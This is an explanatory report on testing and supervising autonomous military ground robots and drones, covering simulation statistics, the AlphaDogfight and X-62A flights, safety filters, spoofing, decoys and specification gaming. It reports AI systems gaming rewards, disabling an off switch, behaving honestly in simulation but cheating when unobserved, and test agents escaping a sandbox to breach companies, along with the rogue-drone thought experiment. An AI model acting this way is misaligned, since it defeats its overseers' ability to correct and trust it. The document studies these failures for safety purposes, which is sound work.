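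Whoever tells a rescuer to maximise the ransom it expects to save is also deciding which crew it helps. Suppose one hijacked ship would fetch a ransom of $5 million and the rescuer has a 30% chance of reaching it in time, while another would fetch $1.5 million and the chance is 90%. The expected savings are $1.5 million and $1.35 million, so the rescuer heads for the first ship. But if each ship has a crew of 20, the rescuer would save an expected 6 people by going to the first and 18 by going to the second.

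Sometimes a better plan removes the conflict. When the ship has to choose between stopping pirates and inspecting a drifting object, it can send a small drone to mark the object with a beacon and come back later. The patrol's planner could do something similar at the flood if someone had told it that the drone can look for dry ground. New information can also change the best choice. In a further run, headquarters had announced that smaller merchant ships now carried water cannon, and a rescuer that ignored this wasted its effort on ships that could defend themselves. Jones and colleagues add that the rescuer should give such news more weight when it comes from headquarters than from a stranger on social media.

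They conclude that a machine needs seven kinds of knowledge to resolve new conflicts as people would expect, including which sources to trust and when it may treat a duty as open to trade-offs. They found no existing method that supplies all seven. They used scenarios only as illustrations and did not ask sailors what they would have done, but their finding is still a good reason not to leave such conflicts to today's automated planners when lives are at stake.

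Brutzman and colleagues at the Naval Postgraduate School took the opposite approach in 2022, assuming that the mission plan had already settled any competition between ethical priorities. This is reasonable for conflicts that staff can find during planning. The company commander can say in her order that the village limit outranks the deadline, and that she would rather lose the robot than have it enter the village. But she can't give such instructions for every combination of obstacles the robot might meet, such as floods, fog and fallen trees.

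In the other cases, there is often time to ask a person. The pirate attacks last up to 30 minutes and the search for the sailor probably longer, so a person could decide both if the radio link is working. If the link is down, the robot follows the lost-link instruction in its order. For an unarmed ground robot, that instruction should usually be to stop, even if the water is rising. If the ship stopped, it would reach neither the sailor nor the port, so its owners have to choose a better instruction before it sails.

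The person who answers also needs the authority to lift the rule. Vestner notes that rules of engagement usually state who may change them at each level of command, and an encoded limit needs the same information attached. If any operator can switch off the village limit, it won't protect the villagers when an operator is under pressure, but someone must be able to lift a mistaken limit before water destroys the robot.

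In *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, Grimal and Pollard ask whether a robot should refuse an order that is manifestly unlawful or breaks the rules of engagement. A robot can refuse an order that would break an area rule. If an operator orders it into the village, the safety filter will hold it at the line until someone with the authority to move the line does so. But if an officer orders an armed robot to fire on soldiers who are surrendering, the robot can refuse only if it recognises that they are surrendering.

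## What training and testing in simulation can show

Before the company commander sends a robot past the village, she needs some reason to believe it will behave as intended. Nobody can tell what the robot will do in fog by reading the trained network in its terrain software, so engineers have to run the system many times, mostly in a simulator, and count what goes wrong.

### Learning in a simulator

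A test unit with five robots might manage 40 one-hour patrols a day, so 3,000 patrols would take it 75 days. A simulator running 100 times faster than real time on each of 100 computers would take 18 minutes. Simulation also prevents damage to real robots during training. A system that learns by trial and error makes mostly errors at first, and it might roll a robot down a bank hundreds of times while learning to handle slopes. Engineers can also produce rare events on demand. If a laser scanner fails on one patrol in 1,000, a field team may wait weeks to see how the robot responds, but in a simulator they can switch the scanner off in every run.

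A training simulator contains models of the vehicle and each sensor, and usually an opponent. At each step, the software in training receives simulated sensor data and issues a command. The vehicle model computes where the command takes the robot, and a scoring program calculates the reward. Over millions of steps, the training program adjusts the software to favour commands that led to high rewards. *AI-Based Training Simulation Environment*, a project begun in January 2026, has a ground robot and a drone much like the patrol's. The ground robot plans its route over a map of slopes, rough ground and obstacles, and the drone learns by trial and error to scan as much ground as possible without exposing itself to threats.

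Software trained in a single simulated world tends to learn details peculiar to that world. Engineers therefore change the conditions from run to run, which they call *domain randomisation*. One run might have dry gravel, a light load and a 50-millisecond delay in the controls, and the next might have wet clay, a heavy load and a 150-millisecond delay. Software that scores well across all the runs can't be relying on one exact value for grip. Wang, discussing the training of AI pilots in Aerospace America, says the hope is that real conditions will fall within the range covered in training.

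It is only a hope, because engineers can't randomise a condition they haven't thought of. A very wide range can also make a robot too cautious. One trained for everything from ice to tarmac may move slowly on both, unless it can work out which one it is on.

### Where the field differs

For a wheeled robot, contact with the ground is probably the largest source of the simulation gap. A simple simulator gives each surface one number for grip, $\mu$, and the braking distance on level ground is

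$$d = \frac{v^2}{2\mu g}$$

where $v$ is the speed and $g$ is 9.8 m/s². At 40 km/h, a robot needs about 10.5 m to stop when $\mu$ is 0.6 and 21 m when it is 0.3. If the robot learned to brake on simulated dry earth and then meets wet clay, it brakes 10 m too late. Real ground also changes under traffic, so the second vehicle along a track has to cross the ruts that the first one left.

Realistic sensor errors are hard to simulate. Engineers often add a small random error to each simulated measurement, which is easy to do, but these errors average out within a second or so. A smear of mud on a lens, by contrast, spoils every image for the rest of the patrol.

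Weather affects the ground and the sensors together. Rain, for example, makes the track slippery and blurs the camera. If a simulator independently assigns poor grip to 10% of its runs and poor visibility to 10%, only 1% will have both. On a real patrol in a wet month, the two would nearly always occur together.

The enemy is the hardest part of a simulation to get right. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes software trained for the arms company Lockheed Martin to fly simulated dogfights, which are close-range fights between fighter aircraft. One version won 58 of 100 fights against an older version and lost 15. Against one of its own component programs, which flew more cautiously, it won only 38 and lost 26. Both opponents came from the same laboratory and used the same simulated aircraft. A real enemy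 may differ far more, and will look for weaknesses in the software.

Pope and colleagues also found that moving the software from one type of graphics processor to another could turn a win into a loss. The outputs differed by about one part in a million, probably because the chips rounded numbers differently, and the error grew as the software issued 50 commands per simulated second. To deal with this, they cut off the extra decimal places during training. The simulated aircraft and opponent had not changed, so a good score may not hold even within simulation.

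### The AlphaDogfight trials

The best-documented case of AI moving from a simulator to a real machine is in air combat. In 2019 DARPA started the AlphaDogfight trials to find out whether software could learn to dogfight in simulation before DARPA tried anything similar in a real aircraft. Eight teams took part, from a four-person firm to Lockheed Martin. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built the simulator around an open-source model of the F-16 fighter. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes how it worked.

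The laboratory also supplied practice opponents. The simplest, called Zombie, flew straight and level at a fixed speed. The most advanced had learned by *self-play*, in which software trains against stored earlier versions of itself. Once the newest version wins often enough, the training program stores it too, and the next version also has to beat it. The laboratory preferred self-play to rewarding each useful manoeuvre, because such rewards often encourage unintended behaviour.

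An aircraft did damage for as long as its opponent was inside a cone 2° wide and between 500 and 3,000 ft ahead of its nose. The simulation did not model bullets. The damage per second was $(3000 - d)/2500$, with $d$ in feet, so it was 1 at 500 ft and 0.4 at 2,000 ft. At its widest, the cone was only about 105 ft across. An aircraft that dropped below 1,000 ft lost, and a fight that lasted five minutes was a draw.

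In the final in August 2020, Heron Systems, a small company, beat Lockheed Martin 16–4. Its software then beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 Weapons Instructor Course 5–0. Pope and colleagues report that Lockheed Martin's software also beat a graduate of the course 5–0, so the result didn't depend on one unusually good entry.

The software had several advantages that it would not have in a war:

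- It received the exact position, speed and attitude of both aircraft, with no sensor noise. As Aviation Today (2020) points out, no pilot or program ever has that in actual combat.
- Its weapon worked like a laser beam, Fortune (2020) reports, so it did not have to allow for a bullet's time of flight.
- It won mainly by shooting head-on, which fighter pilots rarely do. GTRI, the research institute behind one of the entries, adds that pilots don't normally train in virtual reality, and Banger flew in a headset.

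Banger used ordinary F-16 tactics in the early fights. In the last, he survived longer by manoeuvring sharply out of the plane of the fight, though he still lost. A longer series might have been closer, but five fights are too few to tell.

Colonel Daniel Javorsek, who ran the programme, called the simulation a "limited environment" in DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) and told Fortune that pilots "never trust anything that's in simulation and modeling alone." The trials are strong evidence that software can learn very precise movement against an opponent that fights back. They did not test tracking, because the simulator gave the software perfect tracking data on its opponent.

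Javorsek hoped that AI would eventually handle "tactical tasks like dogfighting" while the pilot directed the wider battle. Since a dogfight ends with one aircraft shooting at another, the pilot would be delegating the engagement to the AI as well as the flying.

### From the simulator to the X-62A

In December 2022, AI agents flew a full-size fighter for the first time. The aircraft was the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that engineers can program to handle like other aircraft. DARPA had planned to try small drones first but skipped that stage. Later tests replaced more of the simulated elements with real ones.

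| Date | Test | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 12 flights | A real aircraft, with simulated opponents and weapons |
| September 2023 | Dogfights | A real F-16 with a pilot as the opponent |
| September 2024 | 14 trials of a safety filter | Pilots deliberately pushing against the limits |
| April 2026 | 27 interceptions in eight flights | A real infrared sensor |

Safety pilots in the cockpit could disconnect the AI with a switch that worked independently of it (Kohler, 2024, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*). An automatic system of "safety trips", which The Air Current dates to the late 1990s, also monitored more than 200 limits on the aircraft. The AI flew defensive manoeuvres first, then offensive ones, and only then flew nose to nose with the F-16, coming as close as 2,000 ft at 1,200 mph.

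The pilots never had to use the switch in the dogfights. This is good evidence that the team had prepared well, but weaker evidence that a pilot could have corrected a pass that was going wrong. If the aircraft were closing at 1,200 mph, they would have covered the last 2,000 ft between them in 1.1 seconds. At that range, safety depended more on the planned flight paths and the automatic limits than on anyone's reflexes.

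It is less clear how well the skills learned in the simulator carried over to real flight. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports no major problems in the first flights but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", and gives no numbers. Defense News (2024) reports that officials refused to reveal how often the AI beat the human-flown F-16. They said the flights were meant to show that they could test such software safely. The flights support that claim, but they don't show that the AI fights as well in the air as it does in simulation.

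A better test would be to run the same software on the same task in simulation and in flight, and publish both scores. Neither DARPA nor the Air Force has given both scores in its accounts of these flights. Lockheed Martin claimed "robust sim-to-real transfer" for its missile-evading software after more than 100 test points on the X-62A, but the company was describing its own product. The Aviationist (2026) also reports that engineers revised the code and loaded it back onto the aircraft within hours, which suggests that the first version needed correcting.

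Even if success rates were published for both simulated and real flights, estimating the gap between them would require many flights. If software succeeded in 95 of 100 simulated runs and 16 of 20 real ones, the measured gap would be 15 percentage points. But with only 20 real runs, the true success rate in the field could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%, so the true gap could be almost nothing or close to 40 points.

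In the programme that Aerospace America describes, the best agents moved up from crude simulators to detailed ones, and at least five went on to about six live flights. This is a sensible way to avoid flying bad software, but an agent can come top partly by exploiting a flaw in the simulator. The winners' scores will therefore tend to fall more in live flight than the average agent's would.

The April 2026 tests filled the largest gap left by AlphaDogfight. Earlier flights had relied heavily on simulated sensor data, but in these tests the AI used live data from an infrared pod to intercept a real T-38 trainer, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026). DefenseScoop doesn't report how many attempts failed, and finding one cooperative jet in the sky over a test range is much easier than finding a truck among farm traffic.

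*Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the Air Force also began letting AI agents fly other modified F-16s in July 2026. Nearly four years after the first AI-controlled flights, it still kept pilots in the cockpit to monitor the agents. The air is also an easier environment than the ground, where a robot can sink into mud or misread tall grass. Success in the air is therefore encouraging for the patrol's drone but weaker evidence for its ground robot.

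### What 3,000 clean runs prove

A commander cares less about the average patrol than about the rare one that goes through the village. Suppose the robot completes 3,000 independent simulated patrols and never crosses the 200 m limit. If the true chance of a violation on each patrol is $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ patrols is $(1-p)^n$. To find the largest $p$ that still fits the result reasonably well, statisticians set this chance at 5% and solve for $p$:

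$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a robot completes 3,000 simulated runs without a violation, the 95% upper bound on its violation rate is about 0.1% of runs. If the true rate were any higher, a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring.

| Runs without a violation | 95% upper bound per run |
|---|---|
| 14 | 19% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

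Even 3,000 simulated patrols without a violation don't rule out a rate of one violation in every 1,000 patrols. An army with 50 such robots, each making one patrol a day, completes 1,000 patrols in 20 days. At that rate, it should expect one violation on average in that time, with a 63% chance of at least one. Whether this is acceptable depends on the harm a violation could cause. An armed robot that briefly crosses the edge of the zone may kill a farmer whom an unarmed one might only frighten.

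The bound also holds only if the runs were independent. If engineers ran each of 30 simulated landscapes 100 times with small variations, they have 3,000 runs but perhaps only 30 independent tests of the terrain software. Even with no violations on those 30, almost 10% of landscapes could still cause one.

Changes to the software weaken the bound too. The X-62A team changed more than 100,000 lines of code over 21 flights, and TWZ's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* describes reprogramming almost every day. Rapid correction is one of the main benefits of such testing, but after each change, the earlier runs are evidence about a slightly different program. Suppose the village test turns up one violation in 3,000 runs and the engineers fix the cause. To claim the 0.1% bound, they have to run the new version 3,000 times without a violation, preferably in conditions they didn't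 use to find the fault.

The most serious weakness is that the bound covers only patrols like the simulated ones. If 2% of real patrols meet a kind of ground fog that the simulator lacks, and the robot enters the village zone on a quarter of those foggy patrols, the real rate is at least 0.5%, five times the supposed maximum. Another million simulated runs without fog would not reveal the problem.

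Even a simulator with fog can't show how often robots will violate their rules against an enemy who, unlike fog, adapts to them. An enemy who finds that a certain decoy works will use it again the next day, so there is no fixed violation rate to estimate.

Simulation is still the best tool for dangers that engineers can identify in advance. In the broken scanner example, 3,000 ordinary runs would include only about three with the fault. If engineers instead break the scanner in all 3,000 runs and see no violations, they can estimate that a broken scanner leads to a violation at most 0.1% of the time. Since the scanner breaks on one patrol in 1,000, this fault adds at most about one violation per million patrols. No field trial could show that in a reasonable time, though the result depends on an accurate estimate of how often scanners fail.

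### What proof and field trials add

A formal proof covers every case within its assumptions, including those that nobody thought to simulate. Control barrier functions like the one that slows the patrol robot near the village can also be used on aircraft. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) gives formal guarantees for a filter that keeps an aircraft inside an area and away from other aircraft. The researchers then tested the filter in simulation on a more detailed model of the X-62A, flown by a neural network, because the real aircraft is more complicated than the equations in the proof.

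*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes the next step, a series of flights in September 2024 in which the X-62A carried a filter of this type with a human pilot at the controls instead of an AI. The filter passed all 14 test points, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to exceed the limits. Statistically, 14 successes can't rule out a failure rate of 19%, and that figure treats them as repeats of a single test, which they weren't. But the flights only had to check whether the real aircraft behaved enough like the model for the proof to apply, and a few hard tests can do this much better than hundreds of easy ones.

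*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) shows how to plan such a flight, using a hypothetical test in which a neural network steers an aircraft back into formation. The plan requires engineers to simulate every scenario beforehand and a safety pilot to watch throughout. Some tests replace the network with a scripted controller so testers can examine the filter separately. The script can steer the aircraft straight at the boundary, which a well-trained network might rarely do.

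The same plan allows flights only in clear weather and within a set band of altitude. These precautions are sound for a first test, but they exclude many wartime conditions. Trials safe enough to run are therefore likely to leave out some of the most dangerous cases, and testers can cover those cases only by relaxing the restrictions one at a time.

For the patrol, a good field trial would use ground that the engineers have never seen, as DARPA's Texas trials did, and would send the robot out at night and in the rain. It would also need an opposing team that is free to lay decoys, jam the positioning signal and park tractors where the robot expects an empty road. Such a team can quickly find a weakness that even a very large number of randomly varied runs would miss. It won't produce a violation rate, because its attacks are not a random sample.

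### Monitoring after deployment

Once the robots are in use, every patrol is also a test under real conditions. After 3,000 real patrols without a violation, the 0.1% bound applies to use in the field, at least until the software, the region or the enemy's methods change. But the army can count only the violations it notices. A robot with a jammed positioning signal may enter the village zone without logging it. An independent check, such as the drone's video or a second positioning system, would catch this.

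A monitor can also look for the simulation gap while the robot is driving. The planner predicts where each command will take the robot, so a small program can compare that prediction with the robot's actual position a second later. One slip on a wet root means little, but if the robot repeatedly travels 2 m further than predicted, its model of the ground is wrong and it should slow down or stop and report. This works for movement because the robot soon measures the result, but not for a label like "military truck", because the robot may never get confirmation of what the vehicle was.

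The safety trips on the X-62A also check the aircraft against fixed limits. An official of the Air Force Research Laboratory said that the trips let the team change the AI and fly it again within hours without raising safety problems. This was possible because the trips check the aircraft's behaviour whatever software is flying it. An army could likewise update the patrol robot's planner often, provided that it leaves the filter and the monitor unchanged or retests them from the beginning. However, the X-62A had pilots aboard in case the trips missed something, while the patrol robot has only a remote operator connected by radio.

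## How a planner can obey its rules and defeat their purpose

A planner can keep every rule and still fail to do what its commander wants. For example, a ground robot that stays away from the village and watches an empty field all night would get a perfect score on a test that counts how often it crosses the 200 m line. The planner's written objective may poorly represent what the commander wants. An enemy may deceive the robot's sensors, so that it obeys a rule on its map but breaks it on the ground. Or the planner may take a step that nobody thought to forbid. Each failure needs a different remedy, since improving the objective, for instance, doesn't correct a false position.

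### The drone that never attacked its operator

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London about a simulated drone that had attacked its own side. According to the organisers' report, reprinted in The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator*, the drone's job was to destroy surface-to-air missile sites, and a human operator gave the final yes or no. The drone got points for destroying sites, and each "no" kept it from earning them, so it killed the operator. When the trainers took points away for that, it destroyed the tower that carried the operator's messages.

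No such simulation took place. Hamilton later said that he "mis-spoke" and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military, though he still called the result a "plausible outcome". The Air Force also denied running such a test. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) could not establish where the thought experiment came from.

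The story is plausible only if the designers make several mistakes at once. The drone has to earn points for destroying sites that the operator refused to approve, because if it earned points only after a "yes", killing the operator would end its supply of points. The software also has to be able to fire without approval, although in the story a person is supposed to have the final word. The simulator has to include an operator and a tower that the drone can destroy, and destroying either one has to stop the refusals. The War Zone asked why anyone would take away points for attacking friendly forces instead of blocking such attacks.

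The story is therefore not evidence about any real drone. However, in real cases too, trainers have penalised one trick and the software has found another.

### Documented cases

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a well-known case in which researchers wanted a simulated robot arm to stack one Lego brick on another, and rewarded it for the height of the first brick's bottom face. The arm turned the brick over instead of stacking it. A reader commenting on a forum copy of the paper asked why the arm hadn't put the brick upside down on top of the other one, which would have scored higher, and guessed that flipping it was the easier gain. If so, gaming a score doesn't take much ingenuity, because trial and error only has to find a loophole that is easier than the task.

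Software has also gamed a task much closer to driving. In a boat-racing video game, a program learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly. It scored about 20% more than human players but never finished a race, according to the online explainer *Specification Gaming*.

In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) deliberately built a loophole to measure it. A simulated cleaning robot works on a grid of 25 squares, four of them dirty. It can move in four directions, vacuum dirt into a bin, or cover dirt with a rug. A sensor counts the squares that don't look dirty, for a maximum score of 24. After 500 rounds of training on that score, the robot scored 23 and had put no dirt in the bin.

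Osei then penalised covering dirt and ending a round with dirt still on board. The retrained robot again scored 23, but it used no rugs and delivered two of the four loads. The penalties may not explain all of the improvement, because half of each training batch now came from recordings of genuine cleaning. In an earlier version, the program accidentally overwrote those recordings, and the robot's real performance fell back towards the original robot's.

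There are several ways to write a bad objective. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) passes on a classification by Pan and colleagues, which fits the patrol well:

- **Misweighting** means scoring the right things in the wrong proportions. An example is a penalty for losing the robot that is too small compared with the value of a few minutes.
- **An ontological error** means measuring the wrong thing in place of the right one, such as counting tracks when the commander wants to know who is using the road.
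- **A scope error** means measuring over too small an area or too short a time. If the score stops at 06:00, a robot with a flat battery at 06:01 loses nothing.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a drone earns its reward for coverage by hovering near the people it serves while its battery runs dangerously low.

### Points for tracked vehicles

Suppose the patrol drone's planner scores one point for each vehicle it tracks. Operators sometimes take over the camera to look at something else, such as a barn, and the drone tracks nothing while they do. It can spend an hour above a ridge road with good radio reception or above a valley road where the link works a quarter of the time. (The figures are invented.)

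| | Ridge road | Valley road |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles passing per hour | 12 | 10 |
| Minutes with a working link | 60 | 15 |
| Minutes when operators take over | 24 | 6 |
| Minutes left for tracking | 36 | 54 |
| Points scored | 7.2 | 9.0 |
| Vehicles reported at once | 7.2 | 1.5 |

A planner that compares the average scores from past flights picks the valley, without breaking any rule, because the flights with poor reception scored better. Its objective doesn't include radio, and it needs no concept of an operator to make this choice.

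*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) quotes a formal test for such scores. A stand-in objective is "unhackable" if raising its expected value can never lower the expected value of the true one. The drone's score fails the test because moving from the ridge to the valley raises the score from 7.2 to 9.0 and cuts prompt reports from 7.2 to 1.5.

Whether software learns this preference depends partly on the training method. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) examines what several methods learn when a supervisor sometimes replaces the software's chosen action. Q-learning, a common method, rates each action as if the software could take the best action at every later step. It would rate the ridge road at 12 and the valley road at 10, and choose the ridge. Evolution strategies, which keep the highest-scoring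 versions of the software, would choose the valley.

Langlois and Everitt also trained software on small puzzles adapted from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017). In one, a supervisor may halt the software on its way to a goal unless it first disables the off switch. Software trained with evolution strategies learned to disable the switch, but software trained with Q-learning did not. In another puzzle, a bottle of whisky gives a small reward but makes later moves erratic. The Q-learning software took the whisky because it ignored the erratic moves, just as it had ignored the supervisor. A drone trained with Q-learning would neither avoid the valley's radio shadow nor seek it out, but it might also ignore damage that distorted its own commands.

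Engineers could instead keep the drone out of the valley with a hard constraint requiring a signal strong enough for video. The planner would still have other ways to avoid interruptions. If the operator is watching three drones and the planner has data on all of them, it can work the busiest road while he is busy with another drone. It can also keep the barn out of the camera's view, so he has no reason to take over. Nor does the constraint stop the planner from scoring the same truck twice by dropping its track and starting a new one.

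Changing the score is better than adding prohibitions. Suppose the planner is credited with its normal 12 points an hour while an operator has the camera. The ridge is then worth 12 and the valley 10, so the planner gains nothing by avoiding the operator. But if only four vehicles an hour pass after 05:30, each minute with the operator in control earns 0.2 points, while each minute the planner keeps the camera earns only 0.07. The planner can then raise its score in quiet periods by pointing the camera at the barn so that someone takes over. Engineers can reduce this incentive by crediting the usual rate for that road at that hour. Awarding points for prompt reports that the commander found useful would be better still, but someone would have to ask her after every patrol.

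### When the rule holds only on the robot's map

Hamilton also warned in his talk that people can easily trick AI, but this got far less attention than the rogue drone. An enemy can mislead the planner without breaking into it by changing what its sensors pick up.

*Spoofing* means sending a receiver false positioning signals. In 2013 a University of Texas team, with the owner's permission, spoofed a 65-metre yacht in the Mediterranean. The crew corrected what looked like a small drift off course, which put the yacht on a parallel track hundreds of metres from the planned one. No alarm sounded, because the false signals had replaced the true ones gradually.

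A ground robot can compare its satellite position with an estimate from its wheels and inertial sensors. If that estimate drifts by 2% of the distance driven, it may be 20 m out after 1 km and 80 m out after the full 4 km. A false offset smaller than the drift will pass the check. The robot can keep the permitted error small by correcting its estimate when it recognises a landmark, such as a bridge.

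The effect of a position error also depends on its direction. If the robot calculates that it is farther from the village than it really is, it can enter the forbidden zone. If it calculates that it is closer, it may conclude that it is already inside the zone, and the safety filter will then make it withdraw. An enemy could cause this second error to push the robot off its route, even with every program on board working correctly.

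An enemy can use decoys to make the robot mislabel objects. On the front-line road where half of the traffic was military, 98% of the recogniser's alarms were correct. Suppose that road has 50 military vehicles and 50 others, and the enemy adds 100 decoys that fool the software nine times out of ten. The recogniser then raises about 47.5 correct alarms and 91 false ones, so only 34% are correct. A robot that requests a strike on a decoy it has labelled as a tank still obeys a rule such as "request a strike only on objects labelled as tanks". The enemy also loses little by placing a decoy if it draws a shell or reveals where the mortar section is.

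People can also alter real objects. In 2018 Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, and a recognition program misread it in every laboratory image and in about 85% of video frames from a moving car. They had designed the stickers for that particular program. An enemy will rarely know the drone's software that well, but may not need to. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre describes a DARPA test in which eight US Marines tried to reach a robot trained to detect people. The robot failed to detect any of the eight, including two who somersaulted for 300 m, two who hid under a cardboard box and one who dressed as a fir tree.

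None of these tricks would fool a sentry for long, and engineers can add each one to the training data once they know about it, but noticing them is harder. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) points out that even ordinary failures in unfamiliar surroundings can be difficult to detect, because nobody can fully trace the basis for a model's decision.

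An enemy can exploit a hard constraint. If the robot must never drive within 5 m of a person, the enemy can stop it by standing a shop mannequin on a narrow track. If the software never treats anything marked with a red cross as a target, the enemy can paint red crosses on ammunition trucks. The laws of war forbid this use of the red cross, but the army can't rely on the enemy to obey them. Dropping the red-cross rule would put real ambulances at risk, so the army has to accept that some ammunition trucks will get through, or refer doubtful cases to a person.

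### Steps that nobody thought to forbid

In 1981 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat entered a national tournament of *Traveller*, a science-fiction game in which players design and fight fleets under a long set of rules. His program EURISKO had tested designs against each other in simulated battles. *Professor Lenat and EURISKO's Winning Fleet* quotes Eric Drexler's account that the other contestants laughed at the odd-looking fleet and then lost to it. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and EURISKO won again. According to players, one of its tricks was to destroy its own damaged ships so that they wouldn't slow the fleet down. Nobody had written a rule against this, apparently because human players hadn't considered killing their own crews.

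In 2026, leading AI developers disclosed that agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with software tools) had done things they were not authorised to do. *It's Time to Rein in Lethal AI Drones* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, recounts how OpenAI agents escaped from a sealed test of their hacking skills and broke into another company, Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the research organisation METR, found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

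The commentary treats these events as a warning about lethal drones, and the comparison is partly sound. *CheatBench* (2026) notes that agents can now act on the systems that evaluate them, and the drone that flew to the valley also raised its score by affecting its supervision. But OpenAI's agents could write and run programs, so they could do practically anything a computer can do. A planner that issues only steering and throttle commands can't break into a company, even if doing so would raise its score. The comparison fits much better where a language model in the upper layer gives orders to several robots and has network access.

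### Does a small set of actions solve the problem?

Defenders of delegation can reply that a driving planner, unlike a hacking agent, can only move the vehicle. Hard constraints define where the vehicle may go, and a separate safety filter enforces them. If the robot is armed, the firing circuit can stay physically disconnected from the planner until a person closes a switch. A drone built this way could not use its weapons to carry out the attack in Hamilton's story, whatever its score rewarded.

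This rules out the most frightening cases and is a good reason to keep the planner's outputs few and simple. But even a short list of actions allows a huge number of plans. A planner that chooses left, right or straight on once a second has about 4 × 10²⁸ possible sequences in a minute. All of them only move the drone, but some take it into the valley with no radio signal. Osei's robot had only six actions and still cheated. A short list of actions limits the kinds of harm a planner can do, but it doesn't make the planner pursue the right goal.

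Hard constraints can guarantee useful work if the designers know every loophole. In Osei's grid, dirt can disappear from the sensor's view only if the robot delivers it, covers it or is still carrying it. The last two are tricks, so the number of squares that seem to become clean equals the deliveries plus the tricks. If a hard limit allowed at most one trick per round, a robot that seemed to clean three squares would have delivered at least two loads. Osei proved this but did not train a robot under the hard limit. Nobody can list every loophole for a road junction, so the patrol's constraints can guarantee that it keeps its distance from the village but not that its reports are useful.

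Software can also learn to evade a supervisor. Langlois and Everitt built a small test in which software could earn 2 points by doing a task honestly or 3 by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. A supervisor first ran the software in a simulator, and if it cheated there, the supervisor aborted the real attempt and imposed a 3-point penalty. In all 100 training runs, software trained with evolution strategies learned to behave honestly in the simulator and cheat in reality. Software trained with Q-learning tried to cheat in both and was caught, which Langlois and Everitt consider preferable because it exposes the scoring flaw.

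The test made cheating easy by labelling simulated and real situations differently. Even without labels, a robot's software might tell them apart, since real mud and sensor faults rarely look like simulated ones. A filter that checks each real command as the robot drives is much harder to evade than a rehearsal beforehand. But if the filter is itself a trained model, the software may learn to produce inputs that defeat it, as happened in an earlier experiment that Langlois and Everitt mention. A filter that only compares a distance and a speed with a formula doesn't have this weakness, though it still needs an accurate position.

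Even a correct intervention can cause problems after it ends. Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, simulated a drone that could control only its rate of turn. It had to cross a 20 m square among ten moving obstacles without leaving the area. They ran each course twice from the same start, once without interruption and once with a supervisor briefly taking over. In about 23% of the pairs, the uninterrupted flight succeeded but the interrupted one failed after the supervisor held the heading for two seconds. When a hostile supervisor steered towards danger, the figure was 30%. These figures leave out flights that crashed during the takeover or in the next second and a half, so they don't count collisions that the supervisor caused directly.

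The drone's memory is part of the explanation. The drone received data on its destination for only half a second at a time, with four-second gaps in between, so it relied on a learned summary of earlier events. During a takeover, that summary filled with the results of manoeuvres the software hadn't chosen. When the researchers copied the disturbed memory into a drone that nobody had interrupted, its collision rate rose by 4.6%. Erasing the memory after each takeover made things worse. A drone running redesigned software that also received a signal marking each takeover had 74% fewer collisions afterwards.

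Conrad and colleagues tested only a simulated drone that relied heavily on its memory. They don't expect the same problem in short-range planners that recompute each manoeuvre from current data, and planners of that type do most of the ground robot's driving. For planners that do rely on memory, engineers should train and test the planner together with its filter, including what happens after the filter hands back control. Shorter corrections also seem safer. In a separate experiment, the failure figure was 48% for one two-second takeover but about 30% for four half-second takeovers.

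The patrol's planner also sends reports, which no limit on movement covers. A report of a "military truck at the junction" can lead the mortar section to ask for a strike. If the planner scores extra points whenever a report leads to a strike, and can influence how the report describes a doubtful vehicle, it will score more by calling a farm trailer a rocket launcher. It will break no rule, since an officer approves the strike and the planner never operates a weapon. The designers can remove this incentive by giving no points for strikes and by having separate recognition software, which the planner can't alter, assign the label and its uncertainty.

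## How much supervision a delegated robot needs

The company commander could have her operator watch both machines all the way to the junction and approve every change of route, or she could leave them alone until they report. An operator who watches closely has more chances to stop a mistake, such as a turn towards the village. But close supervision needs a working radio link and an operator with time to spare, and an army at war is often short of both.

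### The case for leaving the robot alone

The argument for delegation has four premises: the enemy jams radio links, operators get killed, armies have too few operators, and machines react faster than people. The war in Ukraine provides evidence for each, much of it reported in an opinion article in The Cipher Brief that draws largely on statements by Ukrainian officials and military units.

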